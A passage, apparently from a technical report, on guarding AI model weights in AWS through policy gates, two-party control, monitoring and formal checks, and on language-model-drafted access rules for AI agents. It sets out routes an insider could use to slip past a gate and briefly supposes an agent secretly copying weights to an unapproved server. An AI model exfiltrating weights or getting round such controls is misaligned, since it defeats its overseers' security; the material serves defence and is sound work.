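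A combination of three controls would suit the fictional developer best. Attestation can tie the key to approved code, an approval service can control changes to the approved fingerprint, and split keys can protect a backup copy that Serve rarely needs. For each control, a solver can prove that the policies give no one a way to bypass it, but the control itself needs testing or a separate proof.

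### What Anthropic says about two-party control

When Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard in May 2025, it reported more than 100 security controls, including "two-party authorization for model weight access", stricter management of changes and a list of the only programs that employees' computers may run. Anthropic's scaling policy sets the ASL standards, which the company defines as technical and operational measures for training and deploying advanced models safely.

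Anthropic presents these three as examples of best practices that other security-conscious organisations had already established. It is describing a working procedure and does not claim a formal proof. Two-party authorisation also happens at run time, so even a perfect analysis of the access policies could confirm only that every route to the weights passes through the authorisation system. An outside reviewer would want to know whether the control applies to people or to accounts, whether it covers changes to the software that serves the models, and who can change the authorisation system itself.

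Anthropic's report on ASL-3 acknowledges that the initial implementation "will almost certainly not be perfect" and says the security measures target non-state attackers. The scaling policy in force at the time included the company's own employees among the possible attackers but excluded sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. A rule that no single person can read the weights is most valuable against those excluded insiders, because they may already have half the access they need.

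Anthropic singles out another control as more specific to model weights, a limit on how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold them. It works because weights are large. If a model's weights took up one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabits per second, a thief would need more than nine days to copy them out, which gives the company time to notice. Access policies allow or deny each request but don't limit the total amount of data that leaves. A limit on outgoing data can therefore slow a theft through Serve even when every policy check has passed.

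## How can a check be made to run before every policy change?

A *policy gate* rejects a policy change unless a required check has passed. Without one, the developer's invariants hold only while everyone who edits a policy remembers to run the check and accepts the result. A check can run in three places, but it can stop a change only in the first two.

| Place | When the check runs | Who chooses the rule | What gets past it |
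|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's deployment pipeline | before the change | the developer | changes that take another route |
| AWS's own interface | when the change reaches AWS | AWS | anything AWS doesn't count as a violation |
| Monitoring tools | minutes to days after the change | either | access that someone uses before the alert |

### From pull request to deployment

Many organisations keep their policies as text files in a repository, and a program called a pipeline applies the files to AWS. To change a policy, an engineer edits a copy and opens a pull request to ask colleagues to merge it into the main version. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* adds the custom checks to such a pipeline. Its example concerns PassRole, the permission to hand a role to an AWS service such as a virtual server. Anyone who can start a server with the Serve role and log in to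 it can read the weights, so the developer has to guard PassRole on Serve as closely as Serve itself.

Suppose the developer has adapted AWS's pipeline to protect Serve, and an engineer proposes to let a build server pass any role. The edit goes through these steps:

1. The engineer opens a pull request, which starts the pipeline.
2. The pipeline sends the edited policy to CheckNoNewAccess, with a reference policy in the field for the old version. The reference allows everything in one statement and denies PassRole on Serve in another.
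3. The check returns FAIL, because the edited policy allows a request to pass Serve and the reference doesn't.
4. CheckAccessNotGranted tests the edited policy against a list of forbidden actions.
5. The pipeline posts the results as a comment on the pull request.
6. The engineer limits the edit to the roles that the build server needs, and both checks pass.
7. A colleague merges the pull request. The pipeline repeats both checks on the main version and deploys it only if they pass.

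Anyone can still merge a failed edit after the comment in step 5, but step 7 blocks its deployment because the deployment stage runs only after the checks succeed.

This block affects only changes that go through the pipeline. An engineer with permission to edit the bucket's policy can still change it in AWS's web console, so the developer has to take such permissions away from everyone except the pipeline's role. A service control policy can do this by explicitly denying the following actions.

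| Action | How it could bypass the pipeline |
|---|---|
| PutBucketPolicy, DeleteBucketPolicy | changes or removes the statement that denies downloads to everyone except Ana and Serve |
| PutKeyPolicy, CreateGrant | lets another principal decrypt |
| UpdateAssumeRolePolicy, PassRole | lets someone act as Serve |
| AttachRolePolicy, PutRolePolicy | gives a role new permissions |

CreateGrant is easy to overlook because it lets a principal use a key without anyone editing the key's policy. The developer could use the IAM policy simulator to confirm that AWS denies these actions to each of the developer's engineers.

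### A gate inside AWS's interface

Every change to the policy of a bucket in S3, AWS's storage service, reaches AWS as a request, whether it comes from a pipeline, the console or a script, so a check on those requests can't be bypassed. S3 has such a check, called Block Public Access, which rejects any new bucket policy that is public. Bouchet, Cook and colleagues (2020), in *Block Public Access*, describe a check that was already running on millions of policies a day.

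The check needs a definition of "public" that works without any information from the customer. AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access* explains that the check infers from the policy whom the customer trusts, then looks for access by anyone else. Three of AWS's examples show that whether a policy counts as public doesn't depend on how many people have access.

| Who may download | Public? | Reason |
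|---|---|---|
| everyone in one named organisation | no | the organisation controls who its members are |
| anyone named Alice, in a finance department, in any organisation, with a second login factor, from the private address 10.20.30.40 | yes | a stranger can arrange all of this in an account of their own |
| everyone, except that a deny statement blocks all principals outside one named organisation | no | the deny statement removes every stranger |

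The first policy may admit hundreds of thousands of users. The second looks far stricter, but a stranger controls every fact it tests. AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* states the rule more formally. S3 treats a policy as public unless it restricts access to fixed values of certain facts, such as the account, the organisation, the private network or the source address.

Source addresses were the hardest of these to handle. The original check removed the trusted parts of a policy and used a solver to look for any request still allowed. A single such request showed that the policy was public. D'Antoni and colleagues explain why this fails for addresses. If the check trusts no addresses, it reports a bucket as public even when a company has opened it only to its own network. But if it trusts every range that a policy lists, a customer can list all 256 /8 ranges, which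 cover the whole IPv4 address space, and the check won't report the bucket as public. After talking to customers, AWS set the limit at 2²⁴ addresses, the size of one /8 range and the largest block that a single entity owns.

One counterexample no longer settles the question, because the solver has to establish that more than 2²⁴ different addresses can each make some successful request. In the example with Alice and Bob, the formula tests one address from each of the three classes and adds up the sizes of those that succeed:

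```
  (if allowed(r1, 14.0.0.0) then 2^24 else 0)
+ (if allowed(r2, 15.0.0.0) then 2^24 else 0)
+ (if allowed(r3, 20.0.0.0) then 2^25 else 0)  >  2^24
```

Here r1, r2 and r3 stand for the rest of each request, including the user's name. They have to be separate variables because Alice's successful requests come from addresses that begin with 15 and Bob's from addresses that begin with 20 or 21. With one shared variable, the solver could never count both. The version for solvers that can't add lists the smallest combinations of classes that exceed the limit:

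```
(allowed(r1, 14.0.0.0) and allowed(r2, 15.0.0.0))  or  allowed(r3, 20.0.0.0)
```

The number of classes can grow exponentially with policy length, which would make both formulas useless, but in AWS's sample of real policies the number averaged 1.1 and never exceeded nine.

S3 rejects the whole update even if only one statement in the new policy is public, and the previous policy stays in force. Turning the setting on doesn't change a public policy that a bucket already has. For buckets with such policies, a second setting, RestrictPublicBuckets, allows requests only from AWS services and authorised users in the bucket owner's account. If a policy grants a partner's account access and also contains a public statement, the partner loses access too, until someone removes the public statement.

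Block Public Access would stop strangers from accessing the model weights but, like CheckNoPublicAccess, it would accept an edit that let Ben download them. AWS chose the rule so that customers could turn it on with one click, and customers can't replace it with "only Ana and Serve".

### Checks that run after the change

Monitoring tools examine policies that are already in force. Their delays determine how long a mistaken grant stays open before anyone hears of it.

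| Tool | Usual delay | Longer delays |
|---|---|---|
| Access Analyzer, external access | about 30 minutes | up to 6 hours for a type of access point that spans regions, and up to 24 hours if the analyzer misses the notification |
| Access Analyzer, internal access | up to a day | not stated |
| AWS Config | shortly after AWS detects the change | no stated limit |

The first row comes from AWS, which also says that some changes to resource control policies don't trigger a new scan and are covered only by the next periodic one. Config records how resources are set up and tests them against rules, but AWS promises only its best effort on how soon Config records a change. In *there is a delay for aws config log to capture the configuration*, a question on an AWS support forum, a customer reports that a deletion on 7 February didn't appear in Config until 9 February. The person who answered couldn't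 reproduce the delay, so it may have been a fault in one account.

Someone could copy the weights in half an hour. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, one terabyte takes about 13 minutes. If Ben gains GetObject at noon and an alert arrives at 12:30, the developer can remove his access but must assume he already has the file and can decrypt it.

Config rules also test only a resource's own settings, not identity-based or organisation-level policies, so they could confirm that Block Public Access is on but not work out who can read a file. Internal access findings do combine the policies. In a conference talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Jeremiah Dunham, the head of Access Analyzer's engineering team, says that this analysis takes a lot of computation and advises customers to use it only on their most critical resources. The weights bucket is certainly one of these.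 Monitoring is still worth having alongside a gate because it can catch changes that bypass the gate.

### Two safe edits that break the rule together

Suppose a gate enforces the pair rule, under which nobody except Serve may hold both GetObject and Decrypt, and Carl has neither. Two engineers propose edits on the same morning:

```
10:00  Edit 1 lets Carl download. The gate checks it against the current policies: pass
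10:01  Edit 2 lets Carl decrypt.  The gate checks it against the current policies: pass
10:05  Edit 1 takes effect
10:06  Edit 2 takes effect, and Carl can read the weights alone
```

Both verdicts were correct when the gate gave them. The second was out of date five minutes later, because it depended on Carl being unable to download. To prevent this, the gate can handle changes one at a time, applying Edit 1 before it checks Edit 2 against the result. A busy organisation could instead run checks in parallel, record which version of each policy a check used, and repeat the check if any of those policies has changed by the time the edit is ready to apply.

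The two-list form of the rule avoids the problem because each verdict depends on a single policy, so the gate rejects both of Carl's edits no matter when they arrive.

One edit to a policy can still undo another, because AWS replaces a bucket policy as a whole. Suppose Edit 1 removes Ben's access to an old model, but another engineer drafted Edit 2 from the earlier text. If Edit 2 takes effect second, it unintentionally restores Ben's access. The gate will catch this if it compares Edit 2 with the policy now in force, but not if it uses the earlier text, which already gave Ben access. The gate should therefore fetch the current policy from AWS when it runs the check.

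A single change can also break the rule while it is being applied. If Ana and Ben swap jobs, each needs the permission the other had. The pair rule holds before and after the swap, but if the pipeline adds the new permissions before it removes the old ones, both can read the weights in between. The pipeline should remove permissions first and confirm that the removal has taken effect before adding any, since some changes reach different AWS regions at different times. As with any such move, the developer should also re-encrypt the weights before Ana gets Decrypt.

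A delay between checking a change and applying it causes similar trouble even when there is only one edit. A check that passed on Monday may be wrong by Thursday, which is why the second run in AWS's pipeline matters. The policy text can also change, because policy files often contain blanks, such as a role name, that the pipeline fills in during deployment. A check on the unfilled file can miss what the finished policy allows. The gate should check the finished text, record its fingerprint and submit only text that matches.

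### When the solver can't decide

A gate needs a rule for checks that return neither a pass nor a violation. When CheckAccessNotGranted is overloaded or has an internal fault, AWS returns a number of seconds to wait, so the gate can retry after that delay. If the service couldn't process the policy, a retry is unlikely to help.

When a policy is too hard for the solver, the gate has to either reject a change that may be harmless or allow one that may be dangerous. Rejecting causes little disruption if such policies are rare. D'Antoni and colleagues tested their address count on 700,000 policies. With the version that doesn't use arithmetic, at least one solver finished within three seconds on all but seven of them. At that rate, a developer that made 100 policy changes a day would see one undecided check about every three years. Checks that combine several policies may fail more often.

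Allowing undecided changes carries a risk that these figures don't measure, because they describe customers who weren't trying to defeat the solver. A dishonest engineer could fill a policy with overlapping wildcards until the solver ran out of time, and a gate that allowed "unknown" results would then let the policy through. Even without such an engineer, rejecting undecided changes is the better choice. If a wrongly rejected change costs $1,000 in lost work and a stolen model costs $1 billion, allowing an undecided change makes sense only if the chance that it leads to a theft is below one in a million.

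Block Public Access is similarly cautious and treats a policy as public until the analysis shows otherwise. D'Antoni and colleagues don't say what S3 does when a check times out. S3 limits checks to three seconds because customers are waiting for an answer, but a pipeline can give its solvers ten minutes. If they still fail, the engineer can rewrite the policy with exact names instead of patterns, which should take little effort for a bucket that two principals may read.

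### Urgent repairs

Someone will eventually need to change a policy in the middle of the night, and if the gate prevents that, the organisation will build a way around it. Human review causes most of the delay in an ordinary change. The proof usually takes less than a second, so there is no need to skip it in an emergency. For example, if Serve has lost its access and the developer's product is down, restoring that access stays within the reference policy. The gate can let the engineer on duty apply the repair as soon as the proof passes, and a colleague can review it in the morning.

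Removing access is urgent when someone has found a leak. An added deny statement can't give any principal new access, so the gate can apply it immediately, although the statement may cause an outage if it also blocks Serve. This fast route should accept only added deny statements. If it accepted every edit that passes CheckNoNewAccess, it would let through the deletion of a deny that keeps Ben from the weights.

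Restoring an earlier policy can also be unsafe, so the gate has to check it again. The earlier bucket policy passed its check alongside the other policies in force at the time, and some of those may have changed since.

The developer can keep an emergency role for when the checking service is down. Activating the role takes two people and alerts the whole security team, and the role expires within hours. A service control policy can prevent it from changing the policies of the weights bucket, the key and Serve. The role could still repair almost anything else, and a prolonged failure of the checking service would at worst keep the product offline.

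### When AWS edits the policy

Some policies change without any action by the customer, and these changes don't pass through the customer's pipeline. AWS writes and maintains *managed policies* for common jobs, and customers attach them to their own users and roles. AWS notes that customers can't edit these policies and that when AWS updates one, the change affects every user, group and role it is attached to.

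ReadOnlyAccess, a managed policy for people who need to view an account without changing it, shows how often this happens. IAMTrail's *ReadOnlyAccess*, a page from an independent tracker, records 113 versions since 2019, more than one a month. The version of 30 October 2026 covers 3,061 actions. One of its patterns, `s3:Get*`, includes GetObject on every bucket. If an administrator gave Ben this policy because "read-only" sounded harmless, Ben would gain the half of the access he lacks, unless an explicit deny blocked it.

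A gate can catch an administrator attaching such a policy, but not AWS's later edits to it. In December 2021, AWS mistakenly added GetObject to the support policy, and the permission stayed there for eight and a half hours. AWS (2021) says that nobody used the permission or could have, because only a few support systems can take on the role and they have no function for reading stored files. AWS also promised new safeguards. It still makes large changes to the policy, and lists 145 permissions added on 8 December 2025 and another 105 on 29 January 2026.

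The managed policy for AWS's backup service breaks the pair rule by design. AWS describes it as allowing read access to all S3 objects and decryption with all keys, so any role that has it could both read the encrypted weights and decrypt them.

Wildcards in the developer's own policies have a similar effect, because `s3:Get*` will also cover matching actions that AWS adds later. If a policy lets the public perform an action that doesn't exist, S3 Block Public Access still treats the policy as public, since AWS might introduce that action.

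The developer can copy a managed policy into a policy of its own, which then changes only through the gate. A stronger defence is to make access to the weights independent of what identity-based policies allow. The deny statement on the bucket blocks everyone except Ana and Serve, even if AWS adds permissions elsewhere. The key's policy can name Ben and Serve individually instead of delegating to the whole account, so that no managed policy can let anyone else decrypt the weights.

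### Who can change the gate?

An engineer whose edit fails the check may be able to change the check itself. In AWS's example pipeline, the reference policy and the list of forbidden actions are files in a storage bucket. Anyone who can write to that bucket can add an exception for Ben to the reference policy, and the edit that gives him access will then pass. The commands that run the checks are safer because AWS keeps them in the pipeline's settings. If they were in the repository with the policies, one pull request could remove the check and make the edit it would have caught.

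The reference is itself a policy, so CheckNoNewAccess can compare its old and new versions. If the check fails, the new reference permits something the old one didn't, and two people should have to approve it. The edit that needs the looser reference should go in a separate pull request, because reviewers tend to look at the edit and approve the reference without examining it closely.

The gate's role has the permissions that the developer has taken from everyone else. It can edit the bucket's and the key's policies, so it could give itself both GetObject and Decrypt. It therefore violates the path rule, as Ben would if he could edit policies, and the developer has to exempt it by name, as with Serve. Because of this exemption, no person may be able to act as this role or change its code alone. The gate must also protect its own permissions, or an attacker could edit those first.

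Block Public Access has the same weakness if the developer switches it on only for the bucket. AWS warns that someone who can edit the bucket's policy could give themselves permission to switch the setting off, and recommends applying the setting to the whole account. An organisation-level policy can also apply it to a whole organisation, and accounts under that policy can't change their own settings, according to AWS's *Configuring block public access settings for your account*.

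The accounts in an organisation sit under a top-level account, which AWS calls the management account. Service control policies don't restrict the principals in it, and its administrators can detach those policies from all the other accounts, so no gate built from policies can constrain these administrators. The developer has to protect this account by physical and procedural means, such as giving the root password to one person and the hardware key to another, and alerting people outside the administrators' team whenever anyone signs in.

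### A minimal design

Even without a proof that covers all its policies together, the developer can arrange its accounts so that only a few policies determine access to the weights, and check each of those separately.

1. Put the weights bucket, the key and Serve in an account of their own, separate from the top-level account, and switch on Block Public Access for the whole account.
2. In the bucket's policy, deny GetObject on the weights to everyone except Ana and Serve. In the key's policy, let only Ben and Serve decrypt, and let only the gate's role change the policy. In the policy that determines who may act as Serve, name only the service that runs the model's servers.
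3. Use a service control policy to deny the actions that could bypass the pipeline to every role except the gate's.
4. Write a reference policy for each of the three policies in step 2. Store the references where the gate's role can read them but not change them.
5. Put all proposed changes in one queue. For each, fetch the policies now in force from AWS and apply the change to a copy.
6. Check the finished text against its reference. For the bucket, also check the version that keeps the deny statements and allows everything else, so that the result doesn't depend on other policies. Reject the change on any result except PASS.
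7. Compare the finished text with the policy in force, and have someone other than the proposer approve any new access.
8. Submit exactly the text that passed, read it back from AWS to confirm it, and only then take the next change from the queue.
9. Repeat the checks on the live policies every hour, and use internal access findings to look for routes that the references don't cover. If a check fails, assume that someone has copied the file, and re-encrypt the weights under a new key.
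10. Require two people to approve any change to the references, the gate's code, the gate's role or the service control policy. CheckNoNewAccess doesn't accept service control policies, so the approvers have to read every edit to that one themselves.
11. Divide the top-level account's login between two people who don't report to each other.

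## What can still be wrong when a check passes?

If the developer builds this design and every check returns PASS, the solver has found that no request in its model breaks the rule as written. Someone could still steal the weights if the model is inaccurate, the solver has a bug, or the theft doesn't depend on a request that the policies allow or deny. The rule also may not match what its author meant.

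### Errors in the model and the solver

A model describes AWS as it was when somebody last updated the model. Barnett and colleagues' conformance testing is good evidence that their model agreed with AWS's engine, but only for the version they tested. AWS sometimes adds a policy type or changes how two types combine, and a model without the change can give wrong verdicts. An organisation that maintains its own model should keep sending test requests to a real account. The most useful tests are requests that AWS should deny according to the model. If AWS allows one, checks that use the model have been passing policies they should have rejected.

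The most dangerous solver bugs produce a false "unsatisfiable", which makes the gate pass a bad policy. Researchers look for such bugs by *fuzzing*, which means automatically generating many inputs and looking for wrong results. To recognize a wrong result, they need to know the right answer to each new formula. In *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion* (2020), Winterer, Zhang and Su created new formulas with known answers by merging formulas whose answers they already knew.

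For example, "x begins with a" and "y ends with b" are both satisfiable. The fuzzer merges them into one formula and adds a third string, z, which is x followed by y. It then replaces some mentions of x with "the part of z that comes before y". The values that satisfied the original formulas still satisfy the merged one, so a solver that reports that it is unsatisfiable has a bug. In four months this method found 45 bugs in how Z3 and CVC4, two of Zelkova's original solvers, handled arithmetic and strings. Twenty-nine of them could make a solver give a wrong answer. Developers quickly fixed most of the 45.

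The merged formulas are stranger than anything most customers write, so these numbers don't measure how often policy checks go wrong. But Z3 and cvc5 have public bug reports, and a dishonest engineer could search them for an unfixed bug and try to write a policy that triggers it.

If the solver produced checkable proofs, of the kind AWS wanted from cvc5, a proof checker would reject the proof behind a false "unsatisfiable", and the gate could treat the result as undecided. Without such proofs, a developer that runs its own solvers can wait until two of them agree instead of accepting the first answer. Neither precaution catches a formula that misrepresents the policy.

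### Access that the policies don't decide

AWS identifies a principal by its credentials. If someone steals Serve's temporary credentials, AWS correctly lets that person read the weights, and the proof that only Serve can read them remains valid. Short-lived credentials and a condition that limits Serve to the developer's own network make such a theft harder.

Some credentials are links. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers exposed 38 terabytes of sensitive data in 2023 by sharing a download link whose access token gave full control of an internal storage account instead of access to one dataset. Anyone with the link could use it, whatever roles they held. AWS has a similar feature, which would let Ana create a link through which anyone can download the encrypted weights for a limited time. AWS treats these downloads as Ana's, so a list of principals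 with access would still contain only Ana and Serve. Anyone who used the link would still need the key to decrypt the weights.

Customers of the developer's product may not have AWS identities. They send questions to Serve, and Serve makes its own requests to AWS. If a bug let a customer name any file for Serve to return, the request to AWS would look like an ordinary download by an authorised role. The developer would need a separate policy inside the product, perhaps in Cedar, and tests of the code that enforces it.

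The check also doesn't cover AWS's own staff. The policies determine how AWS's engine answers requests, but the people who maintain the hardware and software might be able to reach data without sending a request. Encrypting the weights before uploading them protects the stored file, but not the key while AWS's key service holds it, or the decrypted weights in the memory of Serve's machines. To protect those, the developer has to rely on AWS's internal controls and outside audits of them.

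### A rule that leaves something out

The developer's rules for the weights mistakenly limit only GetObject. S3 has a separate permission, GetObjectVersion, for downloading a specific version of a file. If the bucket keeps old versions, a principal with GetObjectVersion can download the weights without GetObject. The reference policy allows everyone every action except GetObject, so a change that gives Ben GetObjectVersion passes the check.

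A rule that covers only Decrypt on the weights key leaves a similar gap. AWS's key service can also decrypt ciphertext and immediately encrypt it again under another key, and this operation has its own permissions. Someone allowed to re-encrypt data from the weights key to a key of their own can then decrypt the result.

In both cases, the author meant "read the weights" but named only one action that does so. Listing the actions that other principals may perform and forbidding everything else is safer, because forgetting a harmless action then causes only a false alarm. The deny statements on the bucket and the key need the same change.

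*AutoCedar* measured how often a check passes against a wrong rule. In its system, a language model first helps turn plain-English requirements into formal limits on what a policy must allow and the most it may allow. The model then writes a Cedar policy, and a solver checks it against those limits. The experiments used 200 requirements, each with a correct policy that the system was not given.

| Outcome | Cases |
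|---|---|
| Passed every check and matched the correct policy | 178 |
| Passed every check but differed from the correct policy | 19 |
| Did not finish | 3 |

Nearly one in ten passing policies was wrong, and in all 19 cases the error was in the limits. In 17 of them, the limits required the policy to allow something that the correct policy denied. The requirements in this test were more explicit than real documents usually are, because a language model had written them from structured specifications. However, the experiments didn't measure how many mistakes in the limits human reviewers would have caught.

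In one of the paper's examples of such an error, a musician's app has the rule "Band members may download any track". If the app records only that a user's role is "band member", the formal rule lets members of any band download her album. If it records who belongs to which band, the rule can limit downloads to members of her band. Both versions are valid, and no later check can determine which one she meant.

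Before relying on a rule, a developer can test it against a collection of policies that the check must reject, including one that gives Ben GetObjectVersion. This covers only mistakes that somebody has already thought of. A harder test is to put a dummy file in a copy of the account and ask an engineer to read it using a policy that passes the check. The developer can also have two people write the rule separately from the same English sentence and use a solver to compare the results. If one version allows a request that the other denies, somebody still has to decide what the sentence means for that request.

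### Policies drafted by language models

Current language models almost always write valid policies, but those policies often allow or deny the wrong requests. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, gave models 375 English requirements and asked for a Cedar policy for each, with one attempt and no feedback. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar 98% of the time and Claude Opus 5 every time. Only 33.6% of GPT-6 Astra's policies and 30.7% of Claude Opus 5's passed every check of what the policy should allow and deny.

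In one of their requirements, a finance manager can pay invoices only within business hours. The invoice must also have approval, except when the manager is on the corporate network. The correct rule is

manager and business hours and (approved invoice or corporate network)

A natural-looking draft makes the network exception a rule of its own:

(manager and business hours and approved invoice) or (manager and corporate network)

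The draft lets a manager in the office pay an unapproved invoice at midnight. It contains every condition in the requirement, so someone reading it quickly will probably miss the mistake.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, describe other errors that still compile. They used a language model to translate 372 English statements into Rego. Sometimes the model dropped a qualifier such as "for their team", or changed "the assigned nurse" to any nurse. When a statement prohibited an action, the model often wrote only a default refusal, with no rule that explicitly denied the action. AWS makes the same distinction between implicit and explicit denies. A draft with only the default refusal behaves correctly until another rule allows the action. With a single prompt, the model got 62.5% of the prohibitions wrong.

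In each of these studies, the researchers' own method did better than a single prompt.

| Study | Task | Correct with one prompt | Correct with the study's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 375 requirements into Cedar | 33.6% and 30.7% | 48.0%, with a smaller model trained for the task |
| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy | 372 statements into Rego | 15.3% | 50.3%, with drafting in stages and automatic repairs |
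| *AutoCedar* | 200 requirements into Cedar | 66.0% | 89.0%, with formal limits written first |

The rows aren't comparable, because each study defines "correct" differently. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy also require a policy to satisfy a style checker, so some of the failures they count may be harmless. Zhou and colleagues judge policies against limits that AutoCedar built, and those limits are sometimes wrong, so some of the policies they count as failures may be correct. Even so, a developer who used any of these methods for the model weights would have to expect mistakes.

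An earlier experiment suggests that the wording of the request matters a great deal. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 loose English descriptions of 47 AWS policies. Most of the policies it wrote allowed some requests that the original denied and denied others that the original allowed. GPT-4 did much better when an engineer wrote each description in a structured notation, with lines such as "ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/", but writing those lines is already much of the work of writing the policy.

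Asking a language model to explain a policy it wrote isn't a reliable safeguard. In the study that introduced PolicySummarizer, Vatsa and colleagues had models explain 587 AWS policies in English and then rebuild each policy from the explanation alone. With the best model, 93.7% of the rebuilt policies had the same effect as the originals. With the worst, only 15.4% did. For one reasoning model the figure was 36%, yet its explanations of the original and rebuilt policies were very similar. A reviewer who read only those explanations would have missed most of the changes.

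People also make many mistakes when they write policies. Mostofa and colleagues collected 228 public software projects that use Cedar, Rego or a third policy language, OpenFGA. Depending on the language, 40.6% to 55.7% of the projects' own policies failed the language's official validator. A policy that fails validation isn't necessarily insecure, but these failures show that many policies receive little checking.

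Reparo, a tool built by Mostofa and colleagues, uses one model to write a new policy from a project's code, comments and documentation, and another to write test requests from the same material. The policies gave the expected answer on 98.2–99.6% of tests for OpenFGA, 82.0–86.5% for Cedar and 76.3–80.2% for Rego. Mostofa and colleagues warn that a policy can pass these tests and still be wrong, because both models may misread the same document in the same way.

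### Amazon's rules for AI agents

Amazon sells services that use language models to draft rules for AI agents and automated reasoning to check the drafts. Amazon previewed one of these services, Policy in Bedrock AgentCore, in December 2025 (Amazon, 2025) and made it generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). An agent acts by calling tools, such as a program that issues refunds. The service intercepts each tool call that passes through AgentCore's gateway and checks it against Cedar policies. David Richardson, an AWS vice president, gave VentureBeat the example of an agent that may refund up to $100 but must refer anything larger to a person. He said AWS put the control outside the agent because attackers can manipulate an agent's reasoning with text it reads.

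Customers can write these rules in English. A language model drafts the Cedar policy, and the service tests whether the draft fits the descriptions of the tools. According to AWS, automated reasoning then looks for policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. The paper on AutoCedar classes these as generic checks because they have no separate statement of what the particular rule should allow. If the model writes $1,000 instead of $100, the rule is still valid and neither allows nor blocks everything, so it can pass these checks unless a person notices the error.

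An engineer who tried the preview for Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent* (2025) found the drafting convenient for a first version but couldn't tell how much it would handle. AWS has since added a newer language, Dogwood, and the service can translate whole policy documents into it. The service also has a testing mode, LOG_ONLY, which records violations without blocking them. If a team forgot to switch it off, violations would still go through even if the rules were correct.

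AWS Greenlight, previewed on 1 December 2026, takes the drafting further. By default it denies an agent access to all tools and network destinations. As Help Net Security describes it, a team sets up the rules in these steps:

1. The team chooses which connections to allow and which materials the language model may use, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls.
2. The language model drafts rules from these materials.
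3. Automated reasoning looks for rules that conflict and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access.
4. The team reviews the rules and approves them.
5. Greenlight sends them to AgentCore's gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents, which blocks any tool call that breaks them.

Later, the team can supply records of the agent's recent activity, from which Greenlight proposes changes to the rules. These changes also need approval.

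A language model can misinterpret a company's documents when it translates them into formal rules. ITWeb reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said at the launch that mathematical logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation". That can be true only of the later step, from a formal rule to a decision about a tool call.

| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The approved rules don't conflict | automated reasoning about the rules as written |
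| The gateway blocks every call that breaks a rule | correct enforcement, and no way for the agent to act except through the gateway |
| The rules say what the company meant | the language model's draft and the people who approve it |
| The rules cover every important case | the materials that the team supplied |
| Agents can be trusted with high-stakes tasks | all of the above, and so far only Amazon's word |

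The last claim comes from an AWS blog post quoted in TechRadar's *It's truly unlike anything else out there today* (2026). AWS is more careful about a related service that checks AI systems' answers against formal rules. In *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), it acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy. Amazon's figure of "up to 99%" accuracy for that service, repeated in AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, applies only when the translation from English to logic is unambiguous.

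Garman argued for Greenlight by pointing out that an agent that makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps has only about a 35% chance (more precisely, 37%) of completing 1,000 steps without one. Fixed rules remove random mistakes of the kinds they cover. But a wrong rule gives the same wrong answer every time the case comes up, so an agent that repeats a task 1,000 times can make the same error each time.

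Logs are a risky source of rules. *Generation, Not Selection* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model reconstructed policies from access logs. The model recovered eight of nine rules exactly. For the ninth, it produced a broader rule that fitted the same 54 allowed requests but also allowed a request that the true policy denied. Nothing in the log distinguished the broader rule from the true one. Logs also record what agents did, which may differ from what they should have done. If an agent has been copying model weights to an unapproved server for months, a rule inferred from its past behavior could allow the copying.

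The gateway can check only the tool calls that pass through it. An agent with its own AWS credentials could send a download request directly to S3, so the bucket's deny statement would still be needed to block that request.

### Are proofs necessary at all?

In *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, Kaushik (2022) warned that a verification is only as strong as its specification, and that comparing one policy with another is an awkward way to state broad rules. Kaushik, then an undergraduate researcher at UCLA and an intern at a cloud security start-up, had built a simplified version of Zelkova from Backes and colleagues' description. Kaushik argued that Zelkova's formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space", but encouraged people to use such tools before deployment.

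Some of AWS's own findings support this view. Backes and colleagues found that when a formula was unsatisfiable, the contradiction always lay among its simple constraints. The real policies that D'Antoni and colleagues sampled averaged 1.1 address classes. If most policies are this simple, a well-designed search for dangerous patterns might catch most of the mistakes that a solver would. If the rule itself is the weakest part, as AutoCedar's 19 errors suggest, checking a wrong rule more exactly adds little.

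For the model weights, the sceptic could propose an even simpler check. The developer has only three critical policies, which should rarely change, so a gate could reject any version whose text isn't identical to one that two people have approved. This needs no solver or formal rule, and it can't time out. But people must read every edit, including harmless ones, and they often misjudge what a policy allows. Vatsa and colleagues showed 41 participants a policy with several narrow statements and one that opened every S3 bucket. Only 25 correctly described everything the policy allowed.

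That result is stronger evidence against human review than against pattern searches, since a search for wildcards would have found the broad statement. Mistakes that have no suspicious pattern, or the same pattern as a safe policy, are better evidence for solvers. Two examples are the message queue that `ForAllValues` opened to the public and Edit B, which gave Ben access to every model in the bucket by changing one character. A pattern search can catch such mistakes only if someone foresees each one.

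S3's public access check was already running on millions of policies a day in 2020. If a pattern search misjudged one policy in 100,000, it would make ten mistakes per million policies, and some would expose a customer's data. A company that makes 100 policy changes a day would see one such mistake about every three years. Scale is therefore a much stronger reason for AWS to use automated reasoning than for most of its customers, though misjudging a single policy that protects model weights could do great harm.

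A direct comparison would help settle the dispute. Researchers could take a large sample of real policy changes and check each one against the same set of rules using a pattern search, simulated requests and a solver. Where the results differed, they would send the disputed request to a test account to see which was right. They should mainly compare how many serious violations only the solver found with how many false alarms each method raised. The sample should include changes by engineers who were trying to get past the checks, because ordinary mistakes may be much easier to catch.

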